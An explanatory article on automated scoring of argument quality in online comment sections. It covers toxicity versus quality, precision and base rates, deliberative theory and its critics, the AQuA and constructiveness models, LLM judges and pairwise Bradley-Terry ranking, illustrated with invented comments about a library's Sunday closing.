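# Automated scoring of argument quality in online discussion: accuracy, bias, gaming and chilling effects

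## How automated quality scoring of comments works

Automated scoring of argument quality uses software to estimate how well people argue in online discussion. A news site or forum feeds each comment to a statistical model, which returns a score, and the site uses that score to decide whether, where or how prominently the comment appears. Any such automated step is a quality gate. The older tools come from argument mining, a branch of language technology that builds software to find claims, reasons and the links between them in ordinary text. Newer ones are often LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to rate or compare texts.

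Sites automate mainly because moderators cannot read comments fast enough. In 2017 the New York Times had 14 moderators for around 12,000 comments a day and could open comments on only about a tenth of its articles (Fortune, 2017). A new screening tool using machine learning from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw was supposed to raise that to a quarter. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the post that announced Jigsaw's technology, mentioned many sites that had already closed their comment sections altogether.

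### From text to score to action

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the council wants to close the town library on Sundays, and a reader comments: "Keep it open. Sunday is the only day most people with jobs can take their kids, and by the council's own count it's the busiest day of the week."

The site's software passes this text to a model, and the result depends on how the model was built. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) describes one well-documented example, a "constructiveness" classifier. Between three and ten crowdworkers read each training comment and tagged it as constructive or not. The label was the share who said yes, so a comment that six out of ten raters tagged as constructive got 0.6. From thousands of such comments, the model learned to predict a score between 0 and 1 for new text. A score of 0.8 for the library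 comment means, roughly, that the model estimates an 80% chance of a reader finding it constructive, without checking the council's visitor count.

A general language model can score comments by following a plain-language instruction. The site's staff might ask it, for instance, to rate from 0 to 1 how well a comment supports its conclusion. They don't have to collect human ratings first, but they need some to check how good the model's scores are.

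A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold and attaches an action to it. A site can block a low-scoring comment, hold it for a moderator, rank it lower, or ask the writer to revise it before posting. It can also highlight comments that score well. All five actions can use the same model with the same error rate, but a mistake does much more harm under some of them than others.

Suppose the model misjudges the library comment and gives it 0.3. If the gate blocks the comment, the writer loses a say and other readers miss the argument. Probably nobody notices the error, since nobody at the newspaper has seen the comment. If the gate holds it, a moderator can correct the error, but this takes some staff time and delays publication. A comment that appears on Thursday in Monday's thread has missed most of the conversation. Ranking the comment lower keeps it public, but in a thread of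 a thousand comments, hardly anyone reads the nine-hundredth. The writer can still see it on the page, and so has little reason to suspect that it was ranked down.

When a site highlights comments, the obvious mistake is to endorse a weak one. Good comments that the model missed stay where they were, but whether readers still see them depends on the space available. Saltz and colleagues built one of their test pages from the ten top-scoring comments on a politics article that had drawn 1,317. Promoting so few comments is hard to distinguish from demoting the other 1,307.

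Mistakenly asking a writer to revise a comment is the software's least harmful error if the writer can overrule the request. Someone who disagrees can post the comment anyway and is only a little annoyed. But some people may give up instead, and the site will have no record of what they would have posted.

Reddit's Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the "intent" of a community's rule. Volunteer moderators choose whether the tool sends suspect posts to a review queue, filters them or removes them automatically, according to Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*. They can try a rule on old posts before switching it on, and can read logs of why the system acted. Reddit had tested the tool in more than 700 communities by August 2026. The tool enforces community rules and does not score arguments as such, but moderators could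 use it to screen posts for argument quality by writing a rule like "give reasons for your view".

The action taken on a comment also seems to change how people behave afterwards. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, summarises a study of automated moderation in which deleting rule-breaking comments improved users' later posting, but hiding them did not have the same effect. This evidence is indirect, since the comments had broken community guidelines and were not simply badly argued, but it is a reason not to assume that a result for one action applies to another.

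### Well argued and polite are different things

Most automated moderation looks for toxicity. A toxicity score estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude or abusive, but people easily mistake it for a judgement of quality. Two more invented comments on the library show how toxicity differs from quality.

One comment on a council's proposal to close a library on Sundays might read, "Thank you all for such a thoughtful discussion. This is an important issue and I hope we can find a way forward that works for everyone." It is polite but makes no claim about the library and gives no reasons. Another might read, "Only an idiot would shut on Sundays. It's the busiest day by the council's own count, and closing saves less than they spend on hanging baskets." This comment insults the council, then gives two relevant reasons that readers could check.

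A toxicity filter would allow the thank-you note and might well block the insult. A filter that scored only whether the reasons support the conclusion would block the thank-you note and allow the insult. Both would be working correctly, because the two scores measure different things.

In practice, however, some quality scores also depend on politeness. The constructiveness classifier's definition requires "specific or well-reasoned points" made "without disrespect or provocation". *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), which describes a dataset built with Jigsaw, includes the same condition in its definition of "reasoning". The hanging-baskets comment fails under either definition, however good its arguments are. A site may want this, but its staff then can't tell from a low score whether a comment was poorly reasoned or rude. Behrendt and colleagues treat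 rationality and civility as separate dimensions of good public discussion, alongside responsiveness and equality.

### Perspective API and what is replacing it

Much of the research on comment scoring, on toxicity and increasingly on quality, uses Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw that takes a piece of text and returns scores between 0 and 1. It launched in February 2017 with the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia as test partners (Nieman Lab, 2017). It scored toxicity, which Jigsaw defined as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and they argue that researchers relied on it for far more than it could support. In April 2024, Jigsaw added experimental "bridging attributes",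 which score qualities that a site might want to promote (Hi-Network, 2024). *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), which used them to rank comments, lists seven: nuance, compassion, personal story, reasoning, curiosity, affinity and respect. Reasoning comes closest to argument quality, and several of the others have little to do with it.

A site can use such a score to decide when to act on a comment. In the forum software Discourse, for example, the Perspective plugin could ask writers whether they really wanted to post something, and it could flag published posts for moderators. Discourse suggested a toxicity threshold of about 0.85 for questioning the writer and 0.9 for flagging the post, reasoning that a warning before posting could be triggered a little more readily. In the same documentation, Discourse acknowledges that an affectionate message containing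 a swear word would trigger the standard model at its default settings.

Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Sites are moving to general language models. Discourse's staff have been directing customers to the company's own AI tools, which can do the same screening and which each community can adjust. Behrendt and colleagues see a similar shift in research, where general models increasingly do work that used to need a purpose-built classifier and hand-labelled data.

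Perspective applied one company's definition of toxicity on every site that used it. When a model takes its policy from a prompt, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition, as Hartmann and colleagues point out about newer safety classifiers. A forum can now have comments scored against almost any definition of a good argument. A test of one forum's comment gate may therefore reveal little about another's, even if both use the same model.

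### Counting the mistakes

"Accurate" can mean different things when applied to a quality gate, as an example shows. Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, 1,000 poor and 9,000 good, and assume for now that everyone agrees which are which. The gate catches 80% of the poor comments and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones.

| | Removed | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor comments | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
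| Good comments | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of poor comments that the gate catches, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of removed comments that are poor, here 800 out of 1,700, or about 47%. The 900 good comments in the "removed" column are false rejections. So most of the comments this gate removes are good, even though it keeps nine in ten good comments. This happens because good comments outnumber poor ones nine to one, so the 10% of good comments it removes outnumber the 80% of poor comments it removes.

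Readers of this site would still be pleased, because poor comments have fallen from 10% of the page to about 2.4% and readers can't see the 900 good comments that were rejected. Judged by the published page, the filter would seem a success, but someone who read the rejected comments would disagree.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is not a useful measure here. The gate's accuracy is 89% (8,900 of 10,000 decisions), but a gate that published every comment would reach 90%.

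Precision also depends on the mix of comments, so laboratory figures are hard to apply to a live site. If the same gate receives 5,000 poor comments and 5,000 good ones, it removes 4,000 of the poor ones and 500 of the good ones, and its precision rises to 89%. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, a balance unlike that of any real comment section.

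If a site lowers its threshold to remove only the lowest-scoring comments, it will reject fewer good comments but let more poor ones through. The right threshold depends on what the site does with the comments it flags. If a newspaper deletes all 1,700 flagged comments, it loses 900 reasonable ones. If it sends them to moderators instead, the moderators read 1,700 comments rather than 10,000 and can approve the reasonable ones, provided they judge well and have the time.

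### What the evidence has to settle

Real comments don't come labelled as good or poor, although the worked case assumed they did, so the most basic question about any quality score is whether it measures quality at all. Theories of argument and deliberation can define what a score should measure, but researchers need annotation studies to test whether a particular model measures it. In these studies, people rate comments by hand, and researchers compare the ratings with one another and with the model's. High agreement between the model and the raters shows that the model has learned their judgement, probably including any bias they share, such as a preference for long sentences.

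The 900 false rejections would be a more serious problem if they fell mostly on people who write in a certain dialect or hold a certain view than if they fell at random. Controlled tests are well suited to detecting such bias, especially the matched-pair test. For example, a researcher could rewrite the library comment in African American English, keep the argument the same, and compare the scores. A consistent gap across many such pairs points to the dialect as the cause. However, the test cannot show how many real commenters the gap affects.

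People adapt to whatever a site rewards, so it matters whether a writer can raise the score without improving the argument. Adversarial tests check for this by, for example, padding a comment or adding words like "therefore". A successful trick proves that the weakness exists, but not that ordinary commenters would find it or bother to use it.

The hardest question to study is whom automated scoring discourages from commenting. Randomised experiments, which assign people by chance to different versions of a comment section, are the best way to measure how a ranking or warning affects those who see it, though many are short and use mock-ups. Observational studies of deployed systems follow real users over months or years, but sites tend to change several things at once, which makes the effect of scoring difficult to isolate. Server logs and scores also don't include the comments that people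 decided not to write. Researchers can ask about these in surveys and interviews, though people may not remember or report their reasons correctly.

Direct evidence on some aspects of argument scoring is limited, especially where real people are involved. Toxicity filters, Wikipedia's edit-scoring software and automated essay grading have been studied more. They provide useful indirect evidence, but a student who gets an unfair grade can complain to a teacher, whereas a commenter may not realize that an unfair score has moved their post to the bottom of the page.

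## What theories of argument and deliberation count as a good contribution

Designers of scoring systems take their idea of a good comment from two bodies of theory. Argumentation theory, which goes back to Aristotle, is about what makes an argument good. Deliberative theory, a branch of political philosophy, is about how people ought to talk when they must decide something together. We can try both on another invented comment about the library's Sunday closing, this time from a parent: "My son does his homework there on Sundays. I clean offices six days a week, and our flat is too cold to sit still in. Last winter he read every book they have about space."

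### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

By 2017 researchers had built software to score many qualities of arguments but had no shared account of how those qualities were related. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, sorted them into a taxonomy with three main dimensions. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it. It is effective if it persuades its audience, or strengthens a view the audience already holds. It is reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept. The dimensions have eleven sub-dimensions in total, listed here with the verdict a rater might give on the homework comment.

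| Dimension | Sub-dimension | What it requires | Homework comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | Premises are worth believing | Yes |
| | Local relevance | Premises bear on the conclusion | Yes |
| | Local sufficiency | Premises together give enough support | No, it describes one family |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | The writer seems worth believing | Yes |
| | Emotional appeal | Feelings open the audience to the argument | Yes |
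| | Clarity | Language is correct, unambiguous and to the point | Yes |
| | Appropriateness | Style suits the issue | Yes |
| | Arrangement | Issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order | Partly, the conclusion is missing |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | The audience accepts the arguments as worth considering, and how they are put | Yes |
| | Global relevance | The contribution helps people reach a conclusion | Partly |
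| | Global sufficiency | It rebuts the objections one could expect | No, it ignores the cost |

On a scale from 1 to 3, the comment might get 1 for cogency, because one boy's homework isn't enough to decide what a whole town should pay for. It might get 3 for effectiveness, because details like the space books will make many readers want the library open. It might get 2 for reasonableness, because it gives the council information that the visitor count doesn't show but doesn't address the argument about money. Another rater could disagree, especially about effectiveness, which depends on who is reading.

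Verdicts this far apart seem unusual. Three experts scored 320 posts from debate websites for Wachsmuth and colleagues. On the 304 posts that all three considered arguments, the correlation was 0.81 between cogency and effectiveness, 0.78 between cogency and reasonableness, and 0.75 between effectiveness and reasonableness, where 1 would be a perfect match. Perhaps people who argue well tend to do so in every respect, or perhaps the raters' general impression of a post influenced all their scores. Either way, training data like this contains few texts like the homework comment. It also contains few successful uses of emotion, as 235 of the 304 posts got the middle score for emotional appeal, many of them because they didn't attempt any.

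Answers to objections were even rarer. On global sufficiency, which rates how well a post answers objections, 231 posts got the lowest score and only one got the highest. That post defended bottled water and answered the complaint about plastic waste by pointing to compostable bottles. A filter that required rebuttals would have excluded nearly everyone on those websites.

### Habermas and the Discourse Quality Index

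Wachsmuth and colleagues left deliberative theory out of their taxonomy because they saw it as mainly about how groups make decisions, including who takes part and whether they respect one another. The central figure in deliberative theory is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his "discourse ethics", a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect can accept its consequences, and people discover such norms by giving and criticising reasons. Everyone may take part in the discussion, and speakers should justify what they ask for, consider the common good, respect each other, look for agreement and mean what they say.

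*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) turned this ideal into a coding manual, the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). The coder looks for a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen, and then codes the speech in seven categories.

| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1: normal participation |
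| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason without a link to the demand, or only illustrations; 2: one complete link; 3: two or more |
| Content of justification | 0: group interests; 1: neutral; 2a: the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b: help for the least advantaged |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: nothing explicit; 2: at least one positive statement |
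| Respect for other people's demands | 0 to 2, as for groups |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions but disparages them; 2: treats them neutrally; 3: values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs in another debate; 2: offers one that fits this debate |

The index leaves out sincerity because coders can't observe it. It also leaves out politeness, though it does measure respect for groups, demands and counterarguments. Steenbergen and colleagues warn that good manners in an institution with a code of conduct reveal little about genuine respect. Their test case was a February 1998 debate on women's issues in the British House of Commons, where members can be scathing about a colleague while still calling her "the hon. Lady".

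A coder would probably give the homework comment 1 for justification, because it supports its unstated demand only with an illustration. A more generous coder might give it 2, because the manual accepts an unstated link if everyone would clearly understand it. The comment ignores the counterargument about cost and offers no compromise, so it gets 0 for each.

Steenbergen and colleagues calculated an overall score by adding up the codes that correlated with one another. For the Commons debate, these were level of justification (up to 3 points), respect for groups (up to 2) and any appeal to the common good (1 point). The average speech scored 3.98 out of 6. The homework comment would score 2, with 1 point for justification and 1 for implicit respect.

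Now suppose the parent adds, "Closing on Sundays would leave a lot of poorer children with nowhere warm to study." This links the demand to a reason and appeals to the interests of the least advantaged, so the score doubles from 2 to 4, about the Commons average. Jackie Ballard, a Liberal Democrat MP, got credit for appealing to the common good in much the same way, by moving from one constituent on income support to "the many people in that situation". But the parent has offered no evidence about other children, so the sentence that doubled the score is the least well supported part of the comment.

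Some of the index's designers later acknowledged this kind of weakness. Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues (2010), in *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy*, point out that the justification codes record whether a speaker gives reasons and links them to a conclusion, but not whether the reasons are good. A clever speaker can use elaborate arguments to hide a weak one. In ordinary conversation, people leave out steps that everyone can supply, and a coder who misses the context will mark them down.

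### The objection from Sanders and Young

The political scientist Lynn Sanders, in "Against Deliberation" (1997), and the philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that requiring people to generalise in order to be taken seriously made discussion less democratic. In their view, norms of calm, general, reasoned speech reward people who are already privileged and discount other ways of communicating. Young objected to equating reasonable debate with "polite, orderly, dispassionate, gentlemanly argument" (quoted by Bächtiger and colleagues). She wanted room for greeting (openly acknowledging the people one is talking to), rhetoric and narrative. Sanders argued for testimony, in which people tell others what they have lived through.

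The argument's first premise is that the standards favour one manner of speaking. Anyone can check this by reading a coding manual, and the extra two points for the parent's general sentence support it. The next two premises, both empirical, are that socially advantaged people tend to have more command of this manner, and that listeners defer to people who have it, or discount those who don't, whatever the merits of what they say. The last two are value judgements: that stories and testimony contribute something worth hearing that formal argument tends to leave out, and that social position shouldn't decide who gets a hearing. Few democrats would dispute the last premise, so most of the disagreement is about the others.

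Sanders's own evidence came from studies of juries, in which women, non-white and poorer jurors spoke less, rarely became foreman and were interrupted more often. Kim (2025) ran a larger and more recent test in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, analysing 9,810 speeches by 664 young Americans who discussed policy in small groups on a video platform in 2021. On the first day, men spoke for 34% longer than women, and white participants spoke for 22% longer than people of colour. On the second day, the gaps were 54% and 27%. Advantaged participants also made more speeches that argued for or against a proposal, and used more formal language, which the software measured partly by counting articles and prepositions.

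These results give limited support to the claim that the approved manner is associated with advantage. Gender, race, education and group membership together explained less than a tenth of the variation in speaking time. Participants with less education than the baseline group of college students were much more likely to say nothing on the first day, but those who did speak spoke slightly longer than the baseline group. Most participants came from colleges, so the sample provides little evidence about people like the parent who cleans offices.

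A European study that Kim reviews is more directly relevant to the parent's comment. At Europolis, a transnational discussion of European Union policy, working-class participants gave reasons about as readily as the others. They scored lower on the DQI because their reasons were less general, as Young would have predicted. Mainly, they didn't mention the global economy, which counted as a sign of concern for the common good.

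The evidence on deference is mixed. Kim cites an experiment in which the same argument carried less authority when it came from a character who appeared to be a woman. In the 2021 discussions, however, advantaged participants spoke more in the approved manner, but their opinions did not necessarily sway the others. This is reassuring about group discussion, where people hear plain-spoken participants before making up their minds, but less so about a quality gate, which can remove a plainly written comment before anyone reads it.

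Defenders of Habermas can reply that he was describing an ideal for judging real discussions, not a requirement for joining them. Hammond (2025), in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation*, traces the charge of exclusion to this misreading, which supporters of deliberation have often shared with its critics. The reply may defend the theory, but it doesn't justify a website that blocks contributions for falling short of the ideal. Applying the same threshold to everyone doesn't solve the problem either. Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, argue that apparently equal procedures don't guarantee that people take part as equals, because language itself carries power. Whether scoring models give lower scores to particular dialects is a further empirical question.

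### Letting in stories, humour and emotion

Many deliberative theorists responded by widening the standard. Bächtiger and colleagues call the older, Habermasian standard Type I deliberation. It requires sincere participants who justify their positions, yield to the better argument and aim at consensus. Type II deliberation also counts storytelling, rhetoric, humour and emotion, relaxes or drops the demand for sincerity, and pays more attention to what a discussion achieves. The political theorist John Dryzek would even count gossip. Under the Type II standard, an angry protest can contribute to deliberation if it makes people notice a fact they would rather ignore. The DQI has also broadened. The original had no category for humour and gave illustrations a low code, but Kim reports that a 2012 version accepts storytelling as a form of justification.

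Critics object that counting rhetoric and storytelling as deliberation stretches the concept until almost any communication qualifies. Rhetoric can inform an audience, but demagogues also use it to manipulate people. People may also tell their stories without getting any closer to a decision. The objection is especially serious for a quality gate, which cannot select among comments if every form of expression counts equally in their favour.

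The leading advocates of a wider standard don't go that far. Young described greeting, rhetoric and narrative as additions to argument, not substitutes for it, and still expected people to ask each other for reasons. Dryzek would exclude anything that involves coercion or the threat of it, and anything that can't connect the particular to the general. This last test brings back part of what Young objected to, but in a milder form, because the parent's story would pass if a reader could draw the general point from it, even if the parent never stated it.

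Bächtiger and colleagues suggest that a story belongs in deliberation if it supplies information or a perspective the discussion would otherwise lack, gives a hearing to people who are unfairly disadvantaged in making their case, or builds the trust and respect that good discussion needs. They would also judge a discussion in stages, welcoming stories early on and expecting a more systematic weighing of arguments later.

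The homework comment plausibly meets the first two conditions, but its text alone can't establish this. Whether the information is new depends on what other people have already posted, and whether the writer is at a disadvantage depends on who they are. A model that scores each comment separately has no information about either, or about the stage the discussion has reached. Even if it recognised stories perfectly, it would need the rest of the thread and some information about the writer to apply this standard.

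### Choosing the weights

A site that ranks comments by a single number cannot leave the dispute between Type I and Type II open, because the number has to combine several qualities and a person or an algorithm has to set how much each one counts.

Take the homework comment, with 1 for cogency, 3 for effectiveness and 2 for reasonableness. Compare it with the earlier hanging-baskets comment, which insulted the council but gave two relevant reasons. That one might get 3 for cogency, 1 for effectiveness, because the insult puts off undecided readers, and 2 for reasonableness, because it answers the point about money but in a way many people won't accept. If the overall score is a weighted average,

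score = a × cogency + b × effectiveness + c × reasonableness, with a + b + c = 1,

then the homework comment's score minus the other's is 2 × (b − a). With equal weights the two comments tie at 2. If cogency counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the hanging-baskets comment wins by 2.25 to 1.75. Give effectiveness the half instead and the result is reversed. Neither comment has changed, and nobody has disagreed about how good either one is on any dimension.

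Effectiveness is also the only main dimension in the taxonomy with an explicit place for emotion, so giving effectiveness a low weight comes close to taking the Type I side. The two aren't equivalent, because testimony can be worth hearing even when it persuades nobody. A site that credits testimony for its own sake needs another dimension, and has to choose a weight for that too.

Adding up the codes still involves a choice of weights. In the DQI's Commons version, justification could contribute three of the six points and the common good only one, because its scale had more steps. When human raters give a single overall score, each rater decides how much each dimension counts. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, describe the overall rating in the 2017 data as a subjective weighting of the other fourteen dimensions. A model trained on such ratings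 learns some average of the raters' priorities, which may differ from those of the site's moderators.

An LLM judge also needs to be told which qualities matter most. In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) expect such models to judge arguments more reliably than earlier software because the models can draw on knowledge from many contexts. But they say a model doesn't know by default what matters most in a particular setting, and they recommend teaching it the relevant theory and circumstances. If the prompt is just "rate the quality of this comment", the model will still favour some qualities over others, and the site's operators won't know which.

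A site could keep the scores separate, but it needs a rule for combining them to decide which comments to block or promote. Both library comments fail if a comment must score at least 2 on every dimension, but both pass if a 3 on any one dimension is enough. The site must also choose the pass mark, and research offers little guidance. Bächtiger and Lindell note that empirical research on deliberation has not established thresholds for high and low deliberative quality.

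## How quality scores are built, and how closely they match human judgement

Once a site has chosen which qualities to score, it needs software to detect them in comments. Some developers train a model on arguments that people have rated by hand. Others add up the outputs of many narrow models that each detect one feature, and still others prompt a general language model to judge the comment. All of these designs depend on human raters, who often disagree about what makes an argument good.

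### Learning from rated arguments

In 2019 IBM was developing Speech by Crowd, a service that collects arguments from the public and turns them into a narrative, and it wanted to rank the best arguments highest. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company gathered 6,257 arguments on 11 topics, such as flu vaccination and doping in sport, from debate club members and people attending IBM's events. Each argument had to be 8 to 36 words long. Between 15 and 17 crowdworkers then judged whether, leaving their own opinion aside, they would recommend that a friend use the argument "as is" in a speech. Its score was the share who said yes.

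That question suits a speechwriting tool better than a comment section. Toledo and colleagues expected it to lower the scores of arguments with typos, since a friend couldn't read out a garbled sentence. It would probably also lower the score of the homework comment from the library debate, because the friend giving the speech couldn't truthfully repeat the commenter's remark about having a son who reads about space.

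Toledo and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Cohen's κ (kappa), which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. For single arguments, κ was 0.1. If two raters each said yes to 60% of arguments at random, they would agree on 52% of them, and a κ of 0.1 would raise that to only about 57%. The raters agreed fairly well (0.69) on whether each argument was for or against its topic, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the low agreement.

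Crowdworkers also compared 14,000 pairs of arguments and picked the one that most people would prefer. On this task, κ rose to 0.42. Comparison is probably easier because the other argument gives the rater a reference point, but the team had also chosen easier pairs, in which both arguments took the same side, had similar lengths and differed by at least 0.2 in their single scores. For training, the team kept only the 9,100 pairs on which at least 70% of raters chose the same winner. The model beat earlier methods at picking winners, but a model can do well on such pairs and still be poor at close calls, which are common in comment sections.

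Researchers working on news comments used a similar method to answer a different question, whether a comment is constructive. The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus, a widely used dataset from 2020, has 1,121 comments on news articles labelled this way. Under its definition, which Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024) quote in *AQuA*, constructive comments are civil, are relevant to the article and do more than provoke an emotional response. Models trained this way learn one overall judgement. If a site's staff later decide to value evidence more than civility, they have to collect new ratings and train the model again.

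### AQuA: adding up twenty scores

AQuA, short for "additive deliberative quality score with adapters", scores each quality separately and combines the scores only in the last step. It uses twenty models, each of which scores a comment from 0 (clearly absent) to 3 (clearly present) on one feature, such as justification, sarcasm or storytelling. The models are adapters, small sets of extra weights that plug into one shared language model. They learned from about 13,000 German Facebook comments labelled by trained coders.

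The overall score for a comment c is a weighted sum,

s(c) = w₁f₁(c) + w₂f₂(c) + … + w₂₀f₂₀(c),

where f is a model's output and w is its weight. The lowest possible sum is −1.6693 and the highest is 4.9893, so AQuA rescales the result to run from 0 to 5:

AQuA(c) = 5 × (s(c) + 1.6693) / (4.9893 + 1.6693).

Nine crowdworkers voted on whether each of 1,742 comments enriched the discussion. A feature's weight is the correlation between the coders' labels for that feature and the majority vote. Proposing a solution has the largest weight (0.395), followed by justification (0.290). Sarcasm has the most negative weight (−0.152).

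The first library comment reads, "Keep it open. Sunday is the only day most people with jobs can take their kids, and by the council's own count it's the busiest day of the week." Suppose the models give it these scores, and 0 for the other fifteen features.

| Feature | Model's score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3 | 0.209 | 0.627 |
| Factual claim | 3 | 0.183 | 0.549 |
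| Opinion | 3 | −0.111 | −0.332 |
| Justification | 3 | 0.290 | 0.870 |
| Additional knowledge | 2 | 0.147 | 0.293 |
| Sum | | | 2.007 |

Rescaling gives 5 × (2.007 + 1.669) / 6.659, or 2.76. A comment with none of the twenty features would get 1.25, so one can score in the bottom quarter of the scale only if it has features that readers disliked.

If the writer adds "They could close on Tuesday mornings instead", and the model for solutions gives that a 3, the overall score rises from 2.76 to 3.65. The formula doesn't measure whether closing on Tuesdays is a good idea. If the writer instead opens with "Only an idiot would shut on Sundays", and the model for insults gives that a 3, the overall score falls by only 0.13, to 2.63.

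Insults lower the score so little partly because they were rare. Only 70 of the comments used to derive the weights contained one, and a feature that appears in 4% of comments can't correlate strongly with overall quality, even if it makes every one of those comments worse. So the weights reflect how common a feature is as well as how much readers mind it. Other weights are based on very few examples. Referring to another user's personal characteristics has the third-largest positive weight (0.211), which Behrendt and colleagues call surprising. The reason may be that, by their own count, coders had marked this feature in only one of the 178 comments with a label for it. Discrimination also has a small positive weight, based on eight comments.

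The twenty models also differ greatly in accuracy. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure between 0 and 1. It was 0.37 for relevance, 0.48 for sarcasm, 0.56 for factual claims and 0.69 for justification, but 0.87 for questions and 0.97 for polite forms of address. Some of the high scores are weak evidence of accuracy. In the data behind the weights, 1,725 of 1,740 comments had no polite address, so a model that always answered "absent" would score 0.99 on such a set. If the test comments had the same mix of relevance ratings as that data, always answering "clearly relevant" would have scored about 0.46, which is better than the relevance model's 0.37. Yet relevance has the fourth-largest weight, and a comment that wrongly gets 0 instead of 3 for relevance loses almost half a point.

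To test on new material, Behrendt and colleagues machine-translated the SFU news comments into German and scored them. Counting comments that scored 2.3 or higher as constructive gave an F1 of 0.82, but they had chosen 2.3 because it worked best on those same comments. The homework comment, with 3 each for relevance, factual claims and storytelling, scores 2.38 and would just pass. Without the credit for storytelling, it would score 2.14 and fail.

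AQuA also scored speeches from Europolis, the European discussion event where working-class participants had lost points for arguing in less general terms. The three lowest-scoring contributions were all questions, including one from a participant who couldn't follow the discussion and asked whether it was about quotas. A group needs people to ask such questions, but AQuA gives questions a negative weight because the crowdworkers seldom found them enriching.

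*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) applied AQuA to 1,320 discussions between language models, which averaged 2.94, compared with 2.98 for Europolis speakers. A site that ranked comments by AQuA would apparently rank fluent machine-written comments about as highly as those written by people.

### Asking a language model for a rating

A language model can score a comment without any of this training. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) used GPT-4 to rate statements from online video discussions on four criteria: whether a statement gives a justification, adds something new, expands the conversation and leaves room for others to take it further. The last three depend on the rest of the discussion.

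*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of language models with human raters. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both long out of date. The models rated the 320 debate posts that three experts had scored for Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy. Each prompt contained the issue, the post, a definition of one quality dimension and a choice of high, medium, low or "cannot judge". A group of 108 students rated the same posts, using simpler definitions.

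The models were much more consistent than the people. Krippendorff's α (alpha), which measures agreement among several raters and is interpreted much like κ, was 0.40 for the experts and 0.37 for the students. PaLM 2's repeated runs agreed with each other at 0.98 or above, but only at 0.76 to 0.78 when the prompt also requested an explanation. This consistency doesn't show that the scores were right, because a model that always scored short posts too low would be just as consistent.

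Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tested the models' accuracy on posts to which all the experts, or all the students, had given the same score. PaLM 2's agreement with people reached 0.71 on two dimensions, appropriateness and global relevance. GPT-3.5 systematically disagreed with the experts about whether posts gave enough support for their conclusions, which is a central part of cogency. Posts with unanimous scores are also the easy cases. The experts were unanimous about the overall quality of only 134 posts, and about the appropriateness of only 53.

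PaLM 2 also gave no score in about 23% of cases, mostly because Google's content policies stopped it from assessing posts that were offensive or dealt with subjects like pornography. GPT-3.5 failed to answer in about 1%. A gate needs a rule for comments without a score. If it rejects them, people can't argue about some subjects at all, however good their arguments are.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues suggest using models as extra raters alongside people, since adding five PaLM 2 runs to the three experts raised agreement from 0.40 to 0.50. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the increase came mostly from agreement between the PaLM 2 runs. Adding one run lowered agreement to 0.37, and it took three runs to exceed the experts' 0.40.

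### Comparing comments in pairs

A judge, human or machine, can also choose the better of two comments instead of putting a number on one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assigns each comment i a strength a_i, and sets the probability that comment i beats comment j at

P(i beats j) = exp(a_i) / (exp(a_i) + exp(a_j)).

Two comments of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. The chance depends only on the difference between their strengths, so a comment that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance of winning, whatever the two strengths are. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

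Suppose the first library comment beats the homework comment in three out of four comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so the library comment's exp(a) is three times the homework comment's. If the homework comment beats the empty thank-you note in two out of three, its exp(a) is twice the note's. The first library comment's exp(a) is then six times the note's, so the model predicts that it would beat the note in six out of seven comparisons, or about 86%, although nobody compared the two.

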